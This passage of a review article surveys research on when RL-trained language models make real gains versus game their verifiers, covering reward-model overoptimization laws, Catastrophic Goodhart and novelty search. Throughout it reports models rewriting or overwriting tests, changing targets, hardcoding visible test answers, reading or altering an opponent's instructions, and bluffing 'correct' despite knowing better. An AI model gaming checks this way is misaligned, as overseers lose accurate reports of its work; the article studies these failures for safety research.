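Each problem in the experiment is a round of the Countdown numbers game, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and a space for its answer, and another with the code that tests the answer, and it can edit both. It can solve the problem honestly by filling in the answer, or cheat by changing the target, changing the numbers or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check of the arithmetic, which doesn't affect training, shows whether the model really solved the problem.

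The six models that didn't learn to cheat got better at the game itself, although cheating would have earned the same reward. Khalifa and colleagues then prepared these six further with examples from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, as developers often do. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, fewer than 200, still contained cheating, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

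After imitating these examples, the models still hardly cheated. Reinforcement learning then made some of them cheat far more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems, nearly always by rewriting the test.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems. The two runs differed only in whether a small fraction of the earlier examples had shown the model how to cheat. Verifier strength can't explain the different results, because the test was equally easy to rewrite in both runs.

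Other models were less prone to cheating. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after the contaminated examples. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after the original examples, but about 80% of the time when Khalifa and colleagues trained it on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. The 5% set had only 100 cheating examples, fewer than the original set, so the proportion of cheating seems to have mattered more than the number.

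The examples may also have influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach and never changed the tests. The 7-billion-parameter model that had seen cheating examples did almost the opposite. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A habit of cheating learned on one task can carry over to others. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, showing them only some of the tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model wrote the answers to the visible tests into its code, a different trick from the one it had practiced. A language model identified these cases, and its judgments agreed only moderately to substantially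 with those of human reviewers.

Khalifa and colleagues also changed the verifier to penalize tampering, and the prepared model's cheating fell below 20% while its accuracy kept improving. So the outcome depended on both the prior and the verifier, and a developer could have prevented most of the cheating by changing either one.

### Different models in the same games

Finished models also differ in how readily they cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on text-based games with deliberate security flaws. A model could find a file with the answer or a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could also read its opponent's instructions or insert text into them. The software recorded every use of these flaws, so no one had to judge whether a model had cheated.

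The table gives the share of attempts in which five of the models used each flaw. An attempt was three games in a row.

| Model | Answer file | Bug in the code | Reading instructions | Changing instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
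| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

Skill at the games doesn't seem to explain these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won 58.3% and 56.9% of the games in which they didn't cheat, but GLM cheated far more often. Each model made only five attempts at each game, so small differences mean little.

Gemini used the bug less often than any of the other eleven models but changed its opponent's instructions far more often than they did. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behavior in one setting does not predict its behavior in another. To predict gaming from a model's prior, a developer would need to know the probability that the prior gives to the particular exploit the environment allows.

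In separate tests, five models generally cheated more when the games were harder, with fewer guesses in Wordle or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi. If models trained on these harder games, gaming would make up a larger share of their successes at the start, because they cheated more and won less often without cheating. In the softmax example, a large enough shift changes which behavior comes to dominate. Roth and colleagues did not train any models, so this effect on training remains a prediction.

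### Where a program search begins

AlphaEvolve and similar systems make discoveries without training the language model they use. They keep a pool of candidate solutions and repeatedly prompt the model to improve on them. The starting pool acts as part of the prior because each new candidate builds on earlier ones.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, studied this kind of search on five tasks, including packing circles into a square and finding a short route through 100 cities. They found that the median score of the first 15 candidates could predict the best score a search eventually reached. This correlation alone doesn't show that a good start causes success, since a well-designed system might do better at both stages.

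Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore changed the starting point directly. They spent part of a fixed budget on many independent attempts, selected the best candidates, and began the step-by-step search from those. These searches did better on average than searches that spent the whole budget on either independent attempts or step-by-step improvement. In three existing systems, starting from the best early candidate raised final scores by 2% to 21%, depending on the system and the task. The evaluators were the same with and without the better start, so verifier strength can't explain the gains.

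These experiments measured scores, not gaming. An early candidate that exploited the evaluator would probably attract further copies, as an early success does, but the experiments did not test this. They also don't show that the initial candidates determine everything, because the search still improved on them.

### Results that were absent from the prior

A prior can explain why training amplifies one behavior instead of another. The main objection to it as an explanation is that it can't easily account for results the model would never have produced before training, and discoveries are often results of that kind.

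The experiment with new arithmetic problems provides some evidence for the objection. With accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed the best-of-16 score of the untrained model. Wu and colleagues think it learned to combine single steps it could already do well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never surpassed its own untrained best-of-16 score, even with accurate rewards.

Beating the best of 16 attempts doesn't prove that an answer was absent from the prior, since a response with a probability of one in a thousand would rarely appear in so small a sample. But a model can improve a lot by combining familiar steps. If it gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time, it completes all ten only about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes all ten about 60% of the time. With enough steps, a complete solution can start with almost no probability even though the model already performs each step fairly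 often. The prior then explains where the steps came from, and the reward helps explain how the model learned to combine them.

In a study of program search, Sakarvadia and colleagues sampled independent improvements to the same starting program. The model's prompt never changed, so the results reflected what it tended to write from that starting point. Step-by-step search usually found shorter routes than independent sampling for the same budget on the route-finding task, but independent sampling usually did better on circle packing. Search can therefore reach results that the model would rarely produce directly, though it doesn't always.

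Evolved hardware is even harder to explain with a prior. Thompson's search for a tone detector began with random strings of bits, which gave no useful indication that the search would succeed. The prior had some influence, because the chip's physical properties determined which circuits were possible, but this is a much weaker claim than the claim that optimization amplified an existing tendency.

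A defender can answer these cases by redefining "prior" to include everything a model could learn. Mao and colleagues' term *reachability* comes close to this, since it refers to the highest expected performance a model can reach through a given set of training methods within a given budget. The term is useful for comparing models, but saying that a model improved because its reachability was high only repeats that training could improve it. The claim about verifier strength became circular in the same way when its defenders defined a strong verifier as one that no model could game.

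To avoid this, defenders have to measure the prior before training and use it to predict the outcome. Mao and colleagues propose training with random rewards to measure what a model can do, but this would have been misleading for their earlier snapshot. Random rewards raised that snapshot's accuracy by only 4.3 points, while rewards for right answers raised it by 79.5.

The same model and verifier can produce different outcomes. The 26.8-point average gain from random rewards came almost entirely from four of eight runs, which finished with accuracies between 59% and 77.5%. The other four gained no more than a few points on average. All eight runs started from the same snapshot, and so had the same prior. They differed only in which responses the model sampled and which of those the coin flips rewarded.

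## The case that optimization pressure decides

The same model and verifier can give different results depending on how long the model trains or how many attempts the verifier selects from. *Optimization pressure* is how hard this training or selection pushes up the proxy reward. On this view, an imperfect verifier yields real gains under light pressure and gaming under heavy pressure. The programming model that Plesner and colleagues trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge roughly fits this pattern. It improved and then stalled while the judge's scores kept rising.

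### A reward model in place of people

Tracing such a curve with human judges is expensive because every point needs many new comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. For each pair of responses, it labeled the one it scored higher as the better one. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

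They applied pressure in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling draws $n$ responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the responses had moved from the original model by *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after optimization. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

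The gold score first rose and then fell as the language model moved further away. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and the whole gain would be gone at around 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

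In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy, but $\beta$ was smaller for larger proxies. A larger proxy could therefore be optimized further before the gold score began to fall. Optimization pressure determined which side of the peak a run ended on, and verifier quality helped determine where the peak was. This contradicts the claim that verifier strength alone decides the outcome, but it doesn't support the claim that pressure alone does.

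The gold model is a substitute for human judgment, and *Correlated Proxies* reports that the large reward model used as ground truth for a chatbot could itself be hacked under enough optimization pressure. A rising gold score is also evidence that responses are improving, but it doesn't show that the model has discovered anything.

### What later work added

Some methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline, so longer answers can't fully explain it.

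Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the proxy helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Their proof has two parts. First, a model that stays within a divergence of $K$ can shift only so much probability toward good responses, however much information is available about them. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the comparisons provide no more information for further optimization to use.

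They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fit the peak gold scores closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm reached 0.990. The square root's advantage was clearer with larger proxies. Five hundred times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%, so collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make a verifier withstand more pressure. The experiment used the best number of samples for each proxy, up to 8,192, so it tests the height of the peak but not the decline in gold score after it.

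### Why more selection can keep helping

A verifier can be quite inaccurate without ever reaching a peak. Suppose the verifier's score $P$ and the true value $G$ of a candidate are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have correlation $r$. Then

$$G = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is normal and independent of $P$. Choosing the candidate with the highest $P$ reveals nothing about its $Z$, which therefore averages zero. The winner's expected true value is $r$ times the expected maximum of $P$.

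The highest of 16 standard normal scores averages about 1.77. With a weak verifier ($r = 0.5$), the selected candidate has an average true value of 0.88, half of what a perfect verifier would achieve. Selecting from 1,000 candidates raises the average to 1.62. The weak verifier would need roughly 2,800 candidates to match a perfect one with 16, but adding candidates never lowers the average true value of the one it selects.

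The difference between the winner's score and its true value also grows, from 0.88 with 16 candidates to 1.62 with 1,000. But the true value is still rising, and so is the chance that the winner exceeds any fixed standard of success. A developer who watched only the difference might wrongly conclude that the search had begun to game the verifier.

This model explains the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, because the expected maximum grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. It doesn't predict the later fall, which they attribute mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which the proxy's scores no longer track quality.

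Reddy and Karmakar observed both patterns in small programming tasks. Their learned verifier scored a program by which operations it contained, without running it, while an exact verifier ran the program on eight inputs. With one candidate, the average true score was 0.079. Selecting from 2,048 candidates with the exact verifier raised it to 0.831. With the learned verifier, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048. In a much larger space of programs, the true score under the learned verifier leveled off instead of falling. More optimization pressure against a weak verifier can therefore lower the true score or just stop improving it, depending partly on the space of candidates.

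### Errors that selection seeks out

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when errors are not normally distributed. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the verifier's error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Under heavy-tailed error, a model can get a very high average reward while hardly changing. Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. A model could raise the probability of responses with an error above one million to one in 100,000. This would add at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003, far less than best-of-16 sampling produces. The average true value would barely change, because the model would respond as before 99,999 times out of 100,000. If the error were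 normal with standard deviation 1, the same change would require a divergence of about five million.

A KL penalty can't reliably prevent this, because the change adds almost nothing to the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward there are models with arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If instead the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

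These results are about which models exist, and training might not find those models. When Kwa and colleagues examined 16,000 responses scored by an open reward model, Starling 7B, the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for text that Starling overrated, but the best example was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and added only about 0.02 to the average reward. Bounded rewards, such as pass or fail, can't have heavy tails, so this theory doesn't explain why models learned to write only "Thought Process:".

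Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety when their size depends on the quality of the response. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal. The verifier scores a response exactly if its true value is more than one standard deviation from the average, and otherwise adds normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. The figures that follow are new calculations based on their example.

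| Lowest score accepted | Share of candidates accepted | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |

A low threshold removes most of the bad candidates, but a high one lets through few of the good candidates, whose scores are accurate, and many mediocre ones whose scores are far too high. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to 0 as the threshold rises without limit. By this calculation, it reaches a minimum of about 0.3 and then climbs slowly toward 1, the highest true value among the mediocre candidates. Either way, the same verifier gives a better result under moderate pressure than under strong pressure.

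### Limiting the pressure

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Correlated Proxies* recommends a different penalty. It considers a proxy with correlation $r$ to the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. For instance, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally. Optimizing speed alone led automated cars to block a highway on-ramp, so that traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them never arrived. The correlation no longer held because human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps.

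The paper proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ are the changes in true and proxy reward, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy, then

$$\Delta R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta\tilde R - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ term is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the base policy. If a response becomes 100 times as likely, it adds $\log 100$, or about 4.6, to KL divergence and 99 to chi-squared, each weighted by the response's new probability. Chi-squared therefore penalizes behavior that used to be rare much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example, KL divergence is 0.0003, but chi-squared would be about 100 million.

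The bound is conservative. If the proxy is normal, its correlation with the true reward is $r = 0.5$, and optimization shifts its mean by one standard deviation, then $\chi^2$ is about 1.72 and the bound does not guarantee any improvement. Yet if the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal, the true reward would rise by half a standard deviation.

*Correlated Proxies* also recommends comparing policies by their *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions but eventually leads to very different blood sugar levels. The base policy scored −72.6 on the true reward, and unrestricted optimization of the proxy scored −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy, while a chi-squared penalty on occupancy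 gave −47.6.

The evidence for chi-squared itself is weaker. In a pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on occupancy gave the best result. For the chatbot, where penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. These scores also use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer without access to the true reward might not find.

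Another approach is to update the verifier while the model trains. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score if the coefficients stayed the same. Reddy and Karmakar tried something similar with GRPO. With a frozen reward model, the programs' true reward fell by 90% as the proxy reward rose. When they kept retraining the reward model on the results of running a tenth of the programs, the final true reward was six times as high as with the frozen one. Retraining on a language model's verdicts worked less well, so the updates helped more when they added accurate information.

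### Gaming over a training run

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked how gaming develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked three leading models whether the responses met the rubric criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

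Under the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose on scientific questions too, from 63% to 75%, as it had on medical ones. With that judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. Training with the weak judge therefore produced a real improvement before further training partly undid it. With the strong judge, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end.

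More training mostly produced more of the mistakes the weak judge was already making, which fits the view that optimization amplifies existing tendencies. A common mistake was to credit a criterion that required two things when the response contained only one. The judge's own scores did not reveal the problem, since they were highest at or near the end of each run.

Optimization pressure can inflate scores even when the model learns nothing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgments of its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model answered without showing its reasoning and judged without an answer key. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 91% of those written after. Zhou reports that best-of-N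 selection reproduces this pattern in code and competition mathematics without any training. The unchanged model already writes some wrong answers that the judge accepts, and selection picks them out.

Reddy and Karmakar report a similar result with a language-model judge of programs. Instructing another model to mislead the judge did not inflate the judge's scores. But when they searched the same pools of candidates for programs the judge overrated, its scores exceeded the true ones by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

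Zhou's results are good evidence that pressure can cause gaming, but not that light pressure brings real gains, because accuracy never improved under the self-judging reward. The verifier was also decisive, since accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's scores were not inflated when Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers.

More training doesn't always bring more gaming. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of rewarded programs that were faulty did not grow during training, whereas in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* the two checks began to diverge halfway through the run. Gupta and Joshi also mention that models did not learn to exploit an arithmetic checker whose trigger phrase worked only half the time.

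### Pressure, capability and difficulty

Outside controlled experiments, optimization pressure tends to rise at the same time as other factors. Developers give their most capable models longer training, more attempts and harder problems. If a newer model games its tests more often, any of these changes could be the cause.

Gao and colleagues separated optimization pressure from capability by optimizing language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At both sizes, as in the original experiment, the share of wrong new credits began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage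 points. In both studies, optimization mattered more than model size.

Size is only a rough measure of capability, though. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, Phi-3.5-mini lost more true reward under the same verifier after extra initial training made it better at the task. More capable systems may also find exploits that none of these models could. Gao and colleagues say that their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate a proxy, and that their curves might not hold for models that are.

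According to Zhou, a task's difficulty matters less to score inflation than how often the model fails at the task. Without written reasoning, the model's accuracy was about 21% before self-play, and its judged accuracy afterwards exceeded its true accuracy by about 74 points. On another set of mathematics problems, where the model could write out its reasoning, it started at about 84% accuracy and the gap afterwards was only 9 points. Harder competition problems didn't produce a large gap either when the model could reason, since it still solved 64% of them. The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because the judge can inflate the score only by accepting wrong answers. But the first two sets of problems differ, and writing out the reasoning also changes what the judge sees, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

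The view that pressure decides also lacks a common unit for measuring pressure. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and needed more before that score began to fall. The two methods looked more alike when pressure was measured by proxy score, but reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change a great deal in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially. Two runs with the same KL divergence from the starting model can therefore reach quite different solutions.

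## The case that exploration decides

*Exploration* means the candidates that a search tries. Two runs that move equally far from the same model can end up with different solutions because they tried different candidates. On the view that exploration decides the outcome, a run makes a discovery if it reaches honest solutions early and often, and it games the verifier if it reaches an exploit first.

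### A perfect verifier with nothing to reward

Finding the prime factors of a large number is very hard, but checking them is easy. A program confirms that the proposed factors are prime, multiplies them and compares the result with the original number. It never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

Suppose the number is the product of two 300-digit primes. There are more than $10^{297}$ primes of that length, so a model that guesses will never find the right pair. The best known methods for ordinary computers are far faster than guessing, but they can't factor numbers of this size in practice either. Every response therefore fails, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

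Wei's law predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Factoring is possible in principle, since a computer could try every divisor, so it counts against a literal reading of the law. Factoring lacks one of the properties on Wei's list, a continuous reward that ranks wrong answers.

Partial credit is hard to design for this task. Suppose a score measures how close the product comes to 8,051, which is 83 × 97. The guess 61 × 132 misses by 1, so it would score far higher than 83 × 96, which misses by 83 but has one correct factor. A search that followed this score would often move away from the solution.

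Factoring shows that a search with a perfect verifier can produce neither discovery nor gaming. This doesn't refute the claim that verifier strength decides between the two, because that claim covers only high scores, and the factoring search finds none.

### A maze where progress leads to a dead end

A task is *deceptive* if candidates that score better are often further from a solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) studied this problem with an evolutionary algorithm. In a standard test, the algorithm evolves neural networks that steer a robot through a maze, and the usual fitness function rewards robots for finishing close to the goal. In the harder maze, a dead end lies just short of the goal. Robots that enter it score well, while robots on the right path must first move away from the goal and score worse, so evolution favors the robots that enter the dead end.

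Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the distance to the goal:

1. Run each network in the maze and record the robot's behavior, such as where it finishes.
2. Compare this behavior with those of the other robots and with an archive of earlier behaviors.
3. Give the network a higher score the more its behavior differs from the most similar ones.
4. Create the next generation from the highest scorers, and add new behaviors to the archive.
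5. Stop if a robot reaches the goal.

The student paper *NOVELEAT* gives the score for a behavior $x$ as

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ behaviors closest to $x$. If $k$ is 3 and a robot finishes 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbors, it scores 2. A robot that enters an empty corridor and finishes 20, 25 and 30 units from its nearest neighbors scores 25. Once many robots have visited the dead end, going there earns very little.

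The search that rewarded closeness to the goal tended to get stuck in the dead end, and novelty search solved the harder maze significantly more often. Novelty search didn't use a measure of success to guide the robots, although the experimenters still needed one to know when to stop.

The novelty score led to the solution more often than distance to the goal did, even though it is a worse measure of success because it contains no information about the goal. Verifier strength alone therefore doesn't explain the result, even if we count distance to the goal as a weak verifier because it ignored the walls, and count the robots in the dead end as gaming it.

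The maze suits this method because it has a limited number of places to go and the researchers knew that position was a useful way to compare behaviors. Novelty would not help with factoring, because a new pair of wrong primes reveals almost nothing about the right pair. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), which introduced the method, makes the more modest claim that pursuing an objective can prevent a search from reaching it.

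### Ten runs against the same judge

A simpler test is to repeat a language model's training run and change only the random seed. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) did this in *AdvJudge-Zero*, the source of the ten runs mentioned earlier, five of which collapsed into gaming. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of its 8,000 responses. On easier problems from GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed.

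Ten runs are too few to measure the risk precisely. Five collapses out of ten are compatible with a true collapse rate from about 19% to 81%, so the difference between the two sets of problems could be due to chance.

A simple calculation shows how the seed can matter so much. Suppose the untrained model writes a certain exploit once in 8,000 responses, and that this rate stays the same until the exploit first appears. In runs of 8,000 responses, about 63% will try the exploit at least once. If GRPO reinforces it when it appears, those runs will end up with models that behave very differently from the other 37%, even though all the runs started from the same model. Appearing once may not be enough, since right answers can crowd out a rare exploit before it spreads, as happened with "let me verify".

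The verifier affects how much the outcome depends on chance. Retraining this judge stopped the collapses, as described earlier, but all five of Li and colleagues' runs against a different verifier collapsed.

Three runs with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model and the original judge produced 96, 164 and 191 wrongful approvals, all below the cutoff for a collapse. Li and colleagues conclude that a stronger model solves more problems and exploits the judge less. That is plausible, but if each run had a 50% chance of collapsing, all three would still avoid it one time in eight.

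### Gaming that fails, stops and returns

In other experiments, the order in which the model tries things matters even though every run follows the same path. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite its tests, Wu and Tang (2026, *From Rebound to Remedy*) trained that model and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt never suggested tampering. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

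Training went through three phases. In the first ten steps or so, the models often tampered with the tests but usually failed, because their programs couldn't pass the replacement tests either. They then mostly stopped tampering and tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, they resumed tampering, now using tests that always passed, and this became the dominant behavior. All five runs of each model followed this pattern. A developer who checked at step 20 might have concluded that the model had stopped gaming.

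Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve the problems helped the models learn what would pass. The models may also have been bound to find a working exploit eventually. They wrote 256 responses per step, or about 6,400 by step 25, and any exploit that worked would have received a high reward.

The researchers propose that models return to gaming when solving problems honestly earns too little reward. When they trained the same models without giving them access to the tests, Phi-4-mini learned to solve 15.2% of new problems and Llama 6.8%, so honest rewards were rare. With an easier mix of problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering, while Llama still solved fewer and went back to tampering.

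Wu and Tang then limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering. The starting models and the tests were the same throughout, so neither can explain the change in timing. A defender of verifier strength could reply that ignoring correct responses is much like adding false negatives, but the limits didn't make the tests any easier to overwrite.

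### A race between bluffing and learning

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a prediction from the idea that honest reward is scarce. In their setup, a model reads a program and labels it correct or buggy. If it chooses "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns a reward $r$ if a checker confirms the failure. If it chooses "correct", it earns $b$ without any check, because passing tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. Labeling a buggy program "correct" is therefore a *bluff* that always earns $b$.

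If an honest attempt on a buggy program succeeds with probability $p$, it earns $pr$ on average. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ responses in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr-b)$$

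Let $p$ be the probability that the model finds a valid failing input, $r$ the reward for a confirmed bug, and $b$ the reward for a bluff. Honest attempts become more common if $pr/b$ is greater than 1, and bluffs become more common if it is less than 1. If the model finds a valid failing input 70% of the time and the reward for a bluff is 1, the reward for a confirmed bug has to be more than about 1.43 to favor honest attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as standard GRPO does, would change this threshold.

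Bottman and Oblomkov measured $p$ before training and tested the prediction in seven settings. Two used programs, one let a model answer "I don't know" to arithmetic problems, and four had a model judge whether a statement followed from given facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, meaning at most 20% honest answers on items where bluffing was possible.

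The threshold's exact position is less certain. For both programming models, a run at a ratio of 0.95 collapsed and a run at 2.00 stayed honest. Runs at 1.25 fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended. In two other settings, some runs stayed honest at ratios slightly below 1.

Those survivors had improved during training. When a checker rewards only valid attempts, the model gets better at them and $p$ rises. If $pr/b$ passes 1 before honest attempts become too rare, they become more common again. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at a rate equal to the untrained model's success rate. Both rewards had the same expected value at first, but the lottery didn't reward improvement. The table shows how many Datalog runs finished with at least 60% honest answers.

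| Length of proofs | Starting ratio | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 1.07 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Two levels | 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Two levels | 0.93 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Three levels | 0.92 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The lottery is a much weaker verifier than the exact checker, so its failures below 1 partly support the claim about verifier strength. But the lottery prevented gaming at 1.07, while the exact checker failed in all three runs at 0.92.

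Bottman and Oblomkov had used their model of the race to record a prediction that each of those three runs had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None recovered. This only weakly supports the exact odds, since the result also fits a theory that rules out recovery. Their prediction that the checker's runs would still stay more honest than the lottery's was a better test. The checker's runs ended at 20% to 47% honest, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery's.

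The simple ratio leaves out the programs that are correct. Training rewards the model for calling them correct, which also makes it more likely to call buggy programs correct. This explains why runs slightly above the threshold move toward bluffing before they recover. Too large a reward for finding bugs has the opposite effect. At a ratio of 3, the two programming models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

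The order of training matters too. Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded a Datalog model only for valid proofs and refutations, then switched to a scheme that rewarded bluffs. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. When they used the second scheme from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

Models that collapsed could still tell the two kinds of statement apart. A simple classifier applied to the internal activations of collapsed Datalog models ranked the statements in the right order at least 92% of the time. These models were still gaming the reward, because they gave the rewarded answer even though they had the information needed to give the right one.

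### When no honest solution can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied the extreme case of scarce honest reward, in which there is none. They changed the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. They instructed models to follow the task description and stop if the tests were wrong, so any program that passed had cheated.

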